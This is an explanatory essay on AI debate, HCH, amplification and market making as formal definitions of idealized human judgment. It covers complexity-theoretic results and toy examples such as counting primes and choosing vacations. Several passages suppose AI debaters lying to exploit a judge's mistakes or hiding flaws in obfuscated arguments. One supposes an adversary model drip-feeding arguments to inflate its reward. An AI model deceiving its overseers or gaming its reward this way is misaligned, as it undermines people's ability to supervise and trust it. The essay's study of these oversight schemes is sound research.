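# Optimal AI debate as a definition of what an idealized judge would conclude

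## The debate game and the answer it defines

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two systems argue over a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which one won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a training method that rewards the winner, in the hope that honest argument wins. The game can also define an idealized judgment. The answer that would win if both debaters argued as well as possible is a candidate for what the judge would conclude given every relevant argument and enough help to follow it.

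Debate addresses a gap in training that relies on human approval. Almost anyone can judge whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, even though few people could write its control program. But if the system produces a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the overseer never studied, the overseer can't tell whether it is sound or subtly flawed, and so approves whatever looks good. A second AI could point out flaws, but its objections might also be wrong, so someone would have to point out the flaws in those, and so on. Irving and colleagues present debate as the natural limit of this regress.

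### The rules, and a vacation

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question, q.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and declares one debater the winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximize its own probability of winning. Since one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, the game is zero-sum.

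The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for example to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. After training, the system can stop at step 2 and give its answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and a judge who stopped listening there would pick Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so Alaska now looks right. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

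The judge could have felt certain that Bob was right after his opening, then certain that Alice was right after her reply. The debate therefore ends only when a debater resigns, however confident the judge is. Alice also can't change her answer partway through. If she had responded to Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", Bob should have won, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

A single debate leaves out most of what could be said about these places. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) sketches a larger tree of possible debates on the same question. If one debater objects that Bali is too hot, the other can reply that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. If one says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, the other can reply that it is January. The full reason for choosing Bali is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, which no person could read. With ten sensible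 statements available at each of six turns, there are a million possible debates, and the judge reads only one.

A single path through the tree of possible debates is evidence about the rest because the debaters choose the arguments they expect to work best. Alice could have attacked Bali over the heat, the cost or the jet lag, but she picked the passport because she thought it gave her the best chance of winning. If her best attack fails, her weaker ones would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur Go player who can't evaluate a single professional move can still watch two professionals play out a position, count the score, and learn something about who was ahead. This inference depends on the players' skill. If Alice overlooks the objection that would have ruled out Bali, the transcript is poor evidence about the debates that never happened.

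### Value and optimal play

A strategy specifies what a debater will say next after every possible sequence of earlier statements. Under optimal play, each debater uses the strategy that does best against the strongest possible opponent. For a question with two possible answers, one can find the result by working backwards from the end of the debate.

Let Alice defend "yes" and Bob "no", and write H for the judge: H takes in the finished debate and returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. Suppose Bob speaks last. Go through every debate that lacks only his final statement and check whether he has any statement that makes H return 0. If he has, mark that position as Bob's; otherwise mark it as Alice's. Then step back to Alice's last turn. She wins there if at least one of her options leads to a position marked as hers. Continue to the opening. The result is the value of the game,

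v(q) = max over s₀, min over s₁, max over s₂, … of H(q, s₀, s₁, s₂, …),

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the statements in order, Alice pushing the number up and Bob pushing it down. If the judge is erratic and the same debate might go either way, H becomes a probability, and v(q) is Alice's chance of winning when both play optimally.

Working backwards fails when the debaters speak at the same moment, since neither knows what the other is about to say. The more general notion is a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of possibly randomized strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own. A game can have many Nash equilibria, but in a two-player zero-sum game they all give the first player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) builds its formal model of debate on this standard theorem.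 Alice has a strategy that guarantees her an expected payoff of at least the value whatever Bob does, and Bob has a strategy that prevents her from expecting more.

### The definition

The judge's idealized judgment on a question q is the answer that wins the debate game under optimal play when H judges. We can call this the "equilibrium answer".

Philosophers have an older notion of what an idealized judge would conclude, called reflective equilibrium. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes it as the answer people would give if someone helped them past their biases, gave them all the knowledge in the world and let them think for as long as they liked. Nobody can run that procedure, so the essay offers debate as a way to try to approximate it. The essay also expresses doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual people, whose moral judgments come from a messy combination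 of brain processes. Defining the answer as the result of the debate game avoids this problem, because a fully specified game has a value whether or not there is any fact about what a person would think after ten thousand years of reflection. However, that value may differ from what one wanted "idealized" to mean.

The equilibrium answer depends on the judge and the rules, but not on any particular debaters. It is easily confused with three other things. The judge's unaided verdict is what H says after seeing only the question. The verdict after an actual debate also depends on what the two debaters happened to say. The truth, at least for a question of fact, does not depend on the judge, the rules or the debaters.

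*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts before and after a single debate. Non-expert judges chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate in which each side had three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken general view of the topic, so the starting figure does not show how often people would normally be wrong. The final figure is weak evidence about the equilibrium answer, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides without any training for the game, on positions that the researchers had assigned.

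A small experiment by Irving and colleagues comes much closer to optimal play. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole image. One committed to the correct digit and the other to a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Before each move, a search program with full access to the judge tried 10,000 continuations. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, while the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. So for this judge, strong play removed most of the errors, but the dishonest debater still won on about one image in nine.

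The rules allow the winning answer to be false. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the payoffs depend on what the debaters say and what the judge can check. Kovařík and Carey measure the distance between the winning answer and the truth separately, and use it to grade the design of a debate. The equilibrium answer may even belong to a different question. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* argues that once the stakes are high enough, a judge who cares about consequences will reward the debater whose information leads to the best decision for the world, whatever the instructions say about the question being debated.

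### When the game yields one answer

For a yes/no question, the definition gives exactly one answer under mild conditions: the debaters take turns, each has finitely many possible statements, the debate has a fixed maximum length, and the judge always responds to the same debate in the same way. The backward marking then shows that either Alice or Bob has a winning strategy from the opening position, but not both. If the judge's verdicts vary, the definition fails to settle the answer only when the value of the game is exactly one half.

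That single value still depends on the rules of the debate. Ending the vacation debate right after the passport objection favors Alaska, but allowing one more statement favors Bali. The order of speaking can matter too. Kovařík and Carey study a toy version in which each argument reveals one fact about the world and the judge updates on it. Speaking second never hurts a debater, and in some cases each new fact moves the judge from one extreme to the other, so the last speaker gets the whole payoff. They suggest swapping the order of speaking as a check. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Referring to "the" equilibrium answer without naming the rules assumes that the debate runs long enough for further statements to stop mattering.

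Open questions are harder because the debaters also choose what to defend. Kovařík and Carey handle this by having both debaters pick their answers simultaneously. Each pair of answers leads to an argument whose value one can work out in advance, so choosing answers is itself a game, with those values as payoffs. If one answer beats every other, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to choose it, and the definition gives that answer. A judge who ranks all destinations consistently, with no ties, always has such an answer.

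Some judges are not consistent. Suppose that, after the best arguments on both sides, a judge prefers Alaska to Bali, Bali to Crete, and Crete to Alaska. The payoffs to the debater who picks the row are:

| | Alaska | Bali | Crete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Bali | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Crete | +1 | −1 | 0 |

This game has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a debater chooses Alaska, Bali and Crete with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent who picks Alaska expects b − c, one who picks Bali expects c − a, and one who picks Crete expects a − b. The table is symmetric between the debaters, so the game's value is zero, and in equilibrium none of these expected payoffs can be positive. So b ≤ c ≤ a ≤ b, which means all three probabilities are one third.

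The game still has exactly one value, but the answer it returns is random. Having the debaters answer in turn doesn't fix the definition, because the second debater can always name the destination that beats the first debater's. The most sensible reading is probably that this judge has an idealized judgment on each pair of destinations but none on the open question. Ties cause a milder version of this problem. If two answers tie with each other and beat all the others, either one is an equilibrium answer.

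### The central claim, and a judge one can reason about

Whether the equilibrium answer deserves any trust depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They present this as an empirical hypothesis that may hold for some judges and questions but not others. They hope that, if it holds, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, and that training can find something close to such an equilibrium. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the web post that announced the method, acknowledges that there is no guarantee that debaters will play optimally or make correct statements.

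Later theoretical work replaces the hope with exact requirements that differ in strength. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines a zero-sum game for each question and requires that the debater with the correct answer have a strategy that wins with at least a fixed probability against any opponent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions of the kind used in training. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes honest and correct play a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a debater's best choice whatever the opponent does, so the debater needs no special reply to each possible lie.

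Nobody can prove such things about people, so theorists model the judge as an algorithm with limited running time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. For a question 100 symbols long, the square is 10,000 steps. An algorithm whose steps double with each added symbol would need about 10³⁰ steps, too many to run in practice. Polynomial time is a crude model of a human judge, but it captures the idea that a judge can do a reasonable amount of checking and no more.

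The class P contains the yes/no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by itself, such as whether one number divides another. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that such an algorithm can check. An example is whether a given large number has a factor between 1 and a million billion. Finding a factor may take a very long time, but anyone given one can confirm it with a single division.

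Irving and colleagues use these classes to measure how much help extends what a limited judge can do. A judge who answers alone by computing H(q) can solve problems in P. If one AI system supplies a proof x and the judge only checks it, the question becomes whether some x exists with H(q, x) = 1, which lets the judge solve problems in NP. If an opponent can then reply with y, Alice wins when she has some x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. "Is Alaska the best destination?" has this form, because the opponent can refute it by naming another destination that the judge prefers. Each further turn adds another "some" or "every" to the formula. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

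## What optimal debate can settle before a judge with limited time

The classes of problems that debates with a fixed number of turns can settle make up what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. In the table below, ∃x means "for some x" and ∀y means "for every y". The last column gives the machine-learning method that Irving and colleagues pair with each level.

| Turns | Alice wins if | Problems settled | Comparable training method |
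|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P | supervised learning, where the system copies human answers |
| 1 | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP | reinforcement learning, where humans rate the system's answers |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| n, fixed | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1 | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| growing polynomially | the same, with more turns for longer questions | PSPACE | games of varying length |

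If every debate has six turns, debate stays at level six of the polynomial hierarchy however long the questions get. Nobody has proved that the levels differ. Even P and PSPACE might be the same class, in which case a polynomial-time judge would gain nothing from debate, but hardly any researchers expect this.

The last row is Theorem 1 of Irving and colleagues. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many turns gives the right answer. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, as long as its state at each step has a short description. A small example shows how a judge can settle questions this large while checking very little.

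### A false count of primes

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes up to some limit. If the limit is 20, there are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Suppose Alice claims there are nine.

Alice must split the range into two parts and state how many primes each contains. The judge checks that the two counts add up to Alice's total. Bob then picks the part he disputes, and Alice splits that part in the same way. They repeat this until only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

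| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two parts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9 | 8 | 1–10: 5, and 11–20: 4 | 1–10 |
| 1–10 | 5 | 4 | 1–5: 3, and 6–10: 2 | 6–10 |
| 6–10 | 2 | 1 | 6–8: 1, and 9–10: 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9: 1, and 10: 0 | 9 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but then she would have ended up claiming that 15, say, is prime instead of 9. If her total is wrong and her two counts add up to it, at least one count must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one every time, so the error stays inside the disputed range until the range is a single number. If Alice had said eight and split honestly, all her counts would have been true, and every choice by Bob would have led to a true claim. So under optimal play, she gives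 the true count at the start.

Each extra round doubles the range the debate can cover, so 64 rounds cover 2⁶⁴ numbers, or about 18 billion billion. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years to get through them all. The judge does 64 additions and tests one number of at most 20 digits.

Some methods count primes faster than testing every number, but the best exact one that Irving and colleagues cite still takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers up to n bits long. That is about four billion steps for 64 bits, which an ordinary computer can manage, and about 10³⁰ for 200 bits. Even then, the debate needs only 200 rounds.

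Bob needs the true count for at least one part to know which part is wrong, and finding that count is nearly as difficult as answering the original question. If Alice has placed her error on a single number and Bob picks at random, he reaches it with probability 1/16 in the small example and 1/2⁶⁴ in the large one. Optimal play assumes he has unlimited computation and never has to guess. Debaters with limited computation may be unable to find the flaw, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

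The same method works for an average over a large body of data. About 20 halvings reduce a million records to one. But the debaters need to name each subset in a way the judge understands. That is easy for ranges of numbers, but much harder for half of the evidence about whether a medicine is safe.

### From counting to all of PSPACE

The two-line proof of Theorem 1 relies on a textbook result. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a formula that alternates "some" and "every", ends in a polynomial-time check, and is true exactly when the answer is "yes". In the debate, Alice chooses the values after each "some", Bob chooses the values after each "every", and H performs the final check. Alice therefore has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true.

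Most of the proof is the textbook result, which one can prove by halving again. Take a computer with s bits of memory, counting everything that determines what it does next. It has at most 2ˢ possible states. If it ever returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. So if it answers "yes", it does so within 2ˢ steps.

Alice claims that the machine answers "yes". She gives its final state and its state halfway through the run. Bob disputes one of the halves, Alice gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After s rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge applies the machine's rules once to check whether one state leads to the other.

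If the computer answers "yes", Alice can give the real states, so every claim she makes is true. If it does not, at least one half contains a false claim whatever midpoint she gives, and Bob picks that half. Each statement is about s bits long and there are about s rounds, so the debate takes roughly s² bits. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory could run for about 10³⁰¹ steps, but the debate would have about 1,000 rounds and fit in about 125 kilobytes.

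This version of the debate requires a deterministic process. Otherwise, a dishonest Alice could choose outcomes for the random steps that each look plausible but are extremely unlikely together.

Irving and colleagues think the same rearrangement applies to ordinary arguments that seem impossible to shorten. A debater states what the first half of the argument establishes, and the debate then moves to whichever half is in dispute.

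### Why debate goes no further

Optimal debate before a polynomial-time judge also can't settle anything outside PSPACE, because a computer can work backwards through the possible debates without storing them all. The vacation debate, with six turns and ten options at each, has a million possible versions. The computer writes down one transcript, runs the judge on it, notes who won, and replaces the last statement with the next option. Once it has tried all ten, it keeps only a note of whether the debater who speaks at that turn had a winning option. It then goes back one turn and does the same.

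The search never holds more than six statements and a short note for each turn in memory. Running the judge takes polynomial time, and so at most polynomial memory, because an algorithm can fill only a limited amount of memory at each step. For longer debates the search takes exponential time, but it only has to store one transcript at a time. So for any polynomial-time judge, finding the equilibrium answer to a yes/no question is in PSPACE.

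Together with Theorem 1, this means these debates settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Different rules can raise the limit. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate with cross-examination corresponds to the larger class NEXP.

Both halves of the result predate AI debate by decades. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation* (1981), studied a machine that branches in two ways. At some steps it accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at others only if all of them do. Alice chooses the branch at the "at least one" steps, and Bob chooses it at the "all" steps. *Alternation* proves that such a machine, running for polynomial time, solves exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory. The proofs use the halving and the backtracking search described above.

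Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* states the result directly in terms of debates and traces it to a 1976 paper by Chandra and Stockmeyer as well as the 1981 paper. Irving and colleagues' contribution was to let H stand for a person and to use the game to train AI systems.

Alternation also helps judges with limited memory. Chandra and colleagues showed that an alternating machine can solve everything in P with memory logarithmic in the length of the question, which is enough to keep track of a few positions in it. With polynomial memory and no time limit, it can solve everything that an ordinary machine can solve in exponential time.

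A real debate also has a fixed maximum length, and some questions will be too hard to settle within it. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can successfully argue that it is justified. Suppose the question is who wins some very long game, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says that 100 moves won't settle it. They then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Bob proves her wrong if he wins within the limit, but if he can't do so even with his best play, she was right. The judge has to balance rewarding justified ignorance against encouraging answers, since debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to say that nobody can know.

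### How little the judge has to read

A proof of polynomial length can still run to thousands of pages. Irving and colleagues consider a debate over such a proof in unfamiliar mathematics. Alice claims that a particular lemma contains the first mistake, and Bob defends it. Because she said "first", she can't later reject the results before the lemma, and the dispute narrows to one inference.

That inference may involve words the judge has never seen. But someone who doesn't know what a functor is can still follow that if the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, then the free functor is unique. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, because a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. They leave open whether people can judge such debates well enough.

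*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) models the judge as a voter who has time to catch only a few bits of a debate between two candidates. If the candidates agree on the right format, the voter can sample a few random moments and still be nearly certain who won.

They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate of this kind. After the debate, the judge flips a number of coins proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, and uses the results to choose which bits of the transcript to read. The judge reads a constant number of bits, however long the debate was. If "yes" is correct and Alice plays well, the judge always rules for her. If "no" is correct and Bob plays well, the judge wrongly rules for Alice at most half the time, and repeating the check can make that error arbitrarily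 small.

In this method, the debate is a game in which Alice and Bob take turns making n choices, and the complete line of play decides who wins. In each turn, a debater writes out a record of their choices so far, repeating the earlier ones. The record covers every line on which the opponent has properly challenged them. An honest debater only adds to their record. At the end, the judge compares the final two records. If they share a complete line of play, the judge evaluates it and the debate is over.

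If the shared line is incomplete, someone has been stalling. The judge then picks one of Alice's earlier turns at random and checks it, along with Bob's turn just before it, against the final records. Suppose the correct answer is "no" and Alice has been stalling to avoid losing. She can appear to cooperate in at most n − 1 of her turns. In a debate of g turns, the chance that the judge picks one of those turns is at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3). With 100 choices and 10,003 turns, this is just under 2%.

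At this stage the judge still reads a few whole turns, each of which may be long. To reduce this to a few bits, the debaters write their turns in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different messages differ in many places. Alice also ends with a probabilistically checkable proof that the original judge would have ruled for her. This format spreads any error across the whole proof, so the judge can catch it with reasonable probability by checking a few random places.

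This repetition makes the transcript much longer. Drucker estimates that the original construction at least cubes the length, even with the best modern components. His version keeps the transcript's length nearly proportional to the size of the circuit that carries out the judge's calculation, which is a network of gates that each compute one bit from two others.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures a problem's difficulty by how much the judge has to read. A problem's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that a judge without randomness must read, counting both the question and the transcript, for the debater with the correct answer to always be able to force the right verdict. The judge can choose each bit based on the ones already read. The definition doesn't limit the length of the debate or how much the debaters compute.

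The problems a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most some constant times log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by also giving the machine a piece of advice, of polynomial length, that is the same for every question of a given length. The advice is needed because the definition allows a different judge for each length.

The proof that log n bits are enough uses a simple debate. Suppose the judge's calculation is a circuit with m gates, and Alice defends the answer "no".

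1. Alice and Bob hold the original debate.
2. Instead of leaving the judge to work out the verdict, Alice writes down the value of every gate in the judge's circuit.
3. Bob points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice's own figures give the verdict to Bob, he points to the output gate instead.
4. The judge reads which gate Bob pointed to, the value Alice gave for it, and the values of its two inputs.

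Naming one gate out of m takes log₂ m bits, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. If m is polynomial in n, then log₂ m is at most a constant times log n.

The judge can read less because Alice has to write everything down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a debate in which the two sides trace a path through the circuit, from the output gate down to one bit of the question, and the judge reads every move. For a circuit with a million gates arranged in 1,000 layers, the judge might have to read 1,001 bits in that debate, but 23 are enough when Alice writes out her full list.

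For the converse, suppose the judge reads only a·log₂ n bits. Each bit has two possible values, so across all possible readings the judge can look at fewer than nᵃ different places. The debaters can skip any round that the judge would never look at, and the honest debater plays on as if the opponent had given an arbitrary reply in that round. The remaining debate has polynomial length, and a lookup table of the judge's behavior is short enough to serve as the advice.

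The same counting argument gives a lower limit on the number of reads. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, as it does when the task is to decide whether the number of 1s is odd, the judge must be able to reach all n bits, which takes at least log₂ n reads. A judge who makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 reads.

This doesn't contradict the constant number of bits in the earlier result, because Condon and colleagues let the judge read the whole question and count only the bits it reads from the transcript.

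According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a judge needs only about 20 reads to settle a question a million bits long, however complex the problem. Their own formula gives a somewhat higher but still small guarantee of 43 bits if the judge's circuit has n² gates, or 63 bits if it has n³, where n is the question's length in bits.

The judge's memory can also be limited. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, considers a judge who follows the whole debate but can store only a fixed amount of information, however long the question is. Alice and Bob jointly run a machine with several reading heads that move over the question, and Alice reports what each head reads. The judge can follow only one head, so he secretly picks one at random and checks her reports on it. If she lies about any head, there is a fixed chance that he picked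 that one.

In earlier versions, a lie the judge missed could keep the machine running forever. Gezer lets Bob concede the round instead, so the judge can start again with a new random head. With four heads and an allowed error of 1%, his formula gives 35 rounds and 70 coin flips for a question of any length. The method covers every problem in P. An ordinary polynomial-time judge could solve all of these problems alone, but a judge with such a small memory could not.

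The reductions that let the judge read only a few bits depend on knowing exactly how the judge reaches a verdict. Alice needs the judge's circuit to write out the calculation gate by gate, and nobody has one for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human value judgments and judges that are opaque AI models among their open problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* instead treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns 0 or 1, and looks for debates that consult it only a few times.

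### Which judge the theorem is about

Theorem 1 guarantees that for each problem some judge makes debate work, but not that a judge we already have will do so. The judge for the prime count must be able to add and recognize primes, and the judge for Go must know the rules and be able to count the score. A judge who always declares Alice the winner also runs in polynomial time, but with that judge the equilibrium answer to every question is whatever Alice defends.

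One could object that a single judge is enough for all of PSPACE. For every problem in PSPACE, a polynomial-time algorithm can translate its questions into questions about whether a formula of alternating "some" and "every" is true. Anyone who can reliably carry out the final check on such a formula could therefore judge any question in PSPACE once it has been translated.

This gives some support to Irving and colleagues' inference from the PSPACE result that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do. But someone has to translate the question into a formula. This is mechanical for the number of primes up to 2⁶⁴, which has an exact definition. Nobody knows how to do it for "Is Alaska the best destination?" without first settling what the judge would want from a vacation, which is a large part of what the debate was supposed to settle.

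Irving and colleagues say that whether people are above the threshold is an empirical question. Their main worry is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds right. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's best reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, training people to judge better, or at least finding out which kinds of questions people can't judge reliably.

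In "AI safety via debate", Irving et al. also call the complexity results "analogies only". The model's judge is limited but never makes a mistake, and its debaters have unlimited computation. Irving et al. don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude only that, in principle, human feedback need not be what limits a system trained by debate.

If the judge makes mistakes, optimal debate can settle on a false answer. Suppose the judge in the prime debate is right about everything except that he believes 9 is prime. Alice can now claim nine primes up to 20 and win, because the debate ends at the number 9 and the judge agrees with her. If she gives the true count of eight, Bob steers the debate to 9, she has to say it isn't prime, and she loses. The equilibrium answer is how many numbers up to 20 this judge would call prime. That answer is false, but it is a reasonable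 idealization of his judgment because it combines all of his verdicts on single numbers without arithmetic errors.

Some questions are even more sensitive to mistakes. Suppose the question is whether any number up to 2⁶⁴ has some rare property, and Alice has one turn to name an example. If the judge wrongly accepts one number in a billion, he would wrongly accept about 18 billion numbers in that range. With unlimited computation, Alice can find one of them, so the equilibrium answer is "yes" even if no number has the property.

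## Recursive consultation as another definition of idealized judgment

Debate idealizes a person's judgment by letting two opponents choose what the person hears. Christiano, who helped propose debate, also has a definition of idealized judgment that involves no opponents. His *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person, Hugh, with a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym of the title.

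Suppose someone asks Hugh whether to go to Bali. Hugh might ask one copy of himself about the weather in January and another whether a passport will arrive in time. The second copy might ask a third to look up how long expedited service takes. Each copy works for only a few minutes, but the whole tree of copies can do more thinking than one person could in a lifetime.

H(q, M) is Hugh's answer to the question q when he can consult a machine M. HCH is a machine M that satisfies M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q. This equation can have more than one solution. For example, Hugh might answer "Is Bali better than Alaska?" by asking M "Is Alaska better than Bali?" and reversing the reply, and answer the second question by asking M the first and reversing that reply. M then satisfies the equation for these two questions whether it answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, or "no" to the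 first and "yes" to the second. The definition gives a single answer if the subquestions keep getting simpler until Hugh can answer them alone.

Christiano considers HCH the best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", but also a "pretty problematic" one.

### Amplification

HCH can't be run directly because it would require an endless supply of identical people. Amplification is a training scheme that approximates HCH with an AI system in place of the copies. Irving and colleagues describe four steps in each round.

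1. Hugh takes a question that is too hard for him and splits it into subquestions.
2. The AI system answers the subquestions.
3. Hugh combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. The system trains on the question and Hugh's final answer, so that it learns to give directly an answer that Hugh could reach only with help.

The improved system then helps Hugh in the next round. If it starts by imitating Hugh alone, it learns in one round to imitate Hugh with one level of copies below him, and each further round adds a level. According to a comment on Christiano's post, HCH is the limit of this sequence and would take infinitely many training steps to reach.

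Human time is expensive, so two more models learn to imitate Hugh, one in splitting questions and the other in combining the replies. After training, only the model that answers questions is needed.

### Two routes to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. They match each method with one of two equivalent definitions of PSPACE. Debate corresponds to the problems that an adversarial game of polynomial length can settle, and amplification to the problems that recursion of polynomial depth can settle.

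To count the primes up to 20, Hugh asks one copy to count those from 1 to 10 and another to count those from 11 to 20, then adds their answers. The copies halve their ranges in the same way, until 20 copies each test a single number. The debate about this count uses the same tree but relies on Bob to find the branch with the error, so the judge tests only one number.

The roles also correspond to those in debate. The model that answers questions is like a debater defending an answer, and the model that combines the replies is like the judge. The model that asks subquestions takes the place of the opposing debater, but it learns by copying Hugh's questions instead of trying to defeat the answer.

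### Finding the right question

HCH takes the passport into account only if Hugh or one of his copies thinks of it. In a debate, Alice has to think of it, and the judge only has to see why it matters. Irving and colleagues see this as an apparent advantage of debate, because debate can work even when no human could find a good subquestion, for instance because too many subquestions might be relevant. Debate requires lies to be harder to tell than to refute, whereas amplification in which a human also has to ask the questions requires lies to be harder to tell than to question.

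Training the questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answers would remove this limit. But an opponent would then again be choosing what Hugh looks at, so the scheme would no longer approximate HCH as Christiano defined it.

Debate can also be much shallower than HCH. Suppose there are 1,024 possible destinations and Hugh can reliably compare any two. A debate needs only two moves and one comparison, because Bob can refute any choice but the best by naming a better one. In HCH, Hugh asks copies of himself for the best destination in each half of the list and compares their two replies. The copies do the same, which takes 10 levels and 1,023 comparisons. Consulting more copies at once makes the tree shallower, but its depth still grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations.

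Someone has to know how to divide up the options, which is a more serious difficulty than having ten levels, hardly a problem in itself. A list of places is easy to divide, but "everything that could go wrong with this plan" is not.

### Market making

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a third way to define where a person's judgment would end up. One model, M, forecasts how likely Hugh is to say "yes" at the end of the procedure. A second model, Adv, gives the argument that will change M's forecast the most. M then makes a new forecast, and the two repeat these steps until the forecasts stop changing.

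Say M starts with an 80% chance that Hugh will prefer Bali to Alaska. Adv brings up the passport, and the forecast falls to 20%. Adv then brings up expedited service, and it rises to 75%. If no further argument changes the forecast, the procedure ends, and Hugh's final opinion determines how well M did. Adv earns a reward for the size of each change, here 60 points and then 55. A fully trained M would forecast 75% at the start, because it would anticipate the arguments. After training, the developers keep M and discard Adv.

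The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. If traders can influence an event as well as bet on it, a stable price suggests that nothing they could do would change the event's probability much. In Hubinger's scheme, the event is Hugh's final opinion and the traders' actions are arguments.

Hubinger argues that, for open questions, market making should come closer to reflective equilibrium than debate does, because Hugh hears every potentially convincing position instead of just two. The difference is probably smaller than this suggests under optimal play, since the winning answer in a debate has to beat any rival answer the opponent could have named. Market making might help more with the judge whose preferences among Alaska, Bali and Crete are circular, because he would hear the case for all three before answering. Hubinger accepts that both methods can settle on a falsehood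 if Hugh finds the false arguments more convincing than the true ones.

The scheme also requires Adv to optimize only its reward for the current step. An Adv that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces to collect more reward. Even if Adv doesn't plan ahead, it isn't obvious that training would converge, because Adv gets no reward once M's first forecast is always right.

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adopts market making for systems of several language models, arguing that human judging of debates can't scale to superhuman reasoning. Hubinger's version still has that problem because M learns from a human's final opinion.

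A commenter on Hubinger's post objects that market making is much weaker than debate. Suppose the task is to add a million numbers, and each argument can add only two numbers. Debaters can halve the list about 20 times until they reach the disputed number. In market making, Hugh has no reason to believe Adv's claim about the sum of half the list, so he would need to see about a million additions. Hubinger's revised version lets Adv query M about other questions. Adv can then argue that the total is 900 because M forecasts 500 for one half and 400 for the other. This makes market making look a lot like HCH, with M's forecasts in place of the copies' replies.

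### The classes claimed for each method

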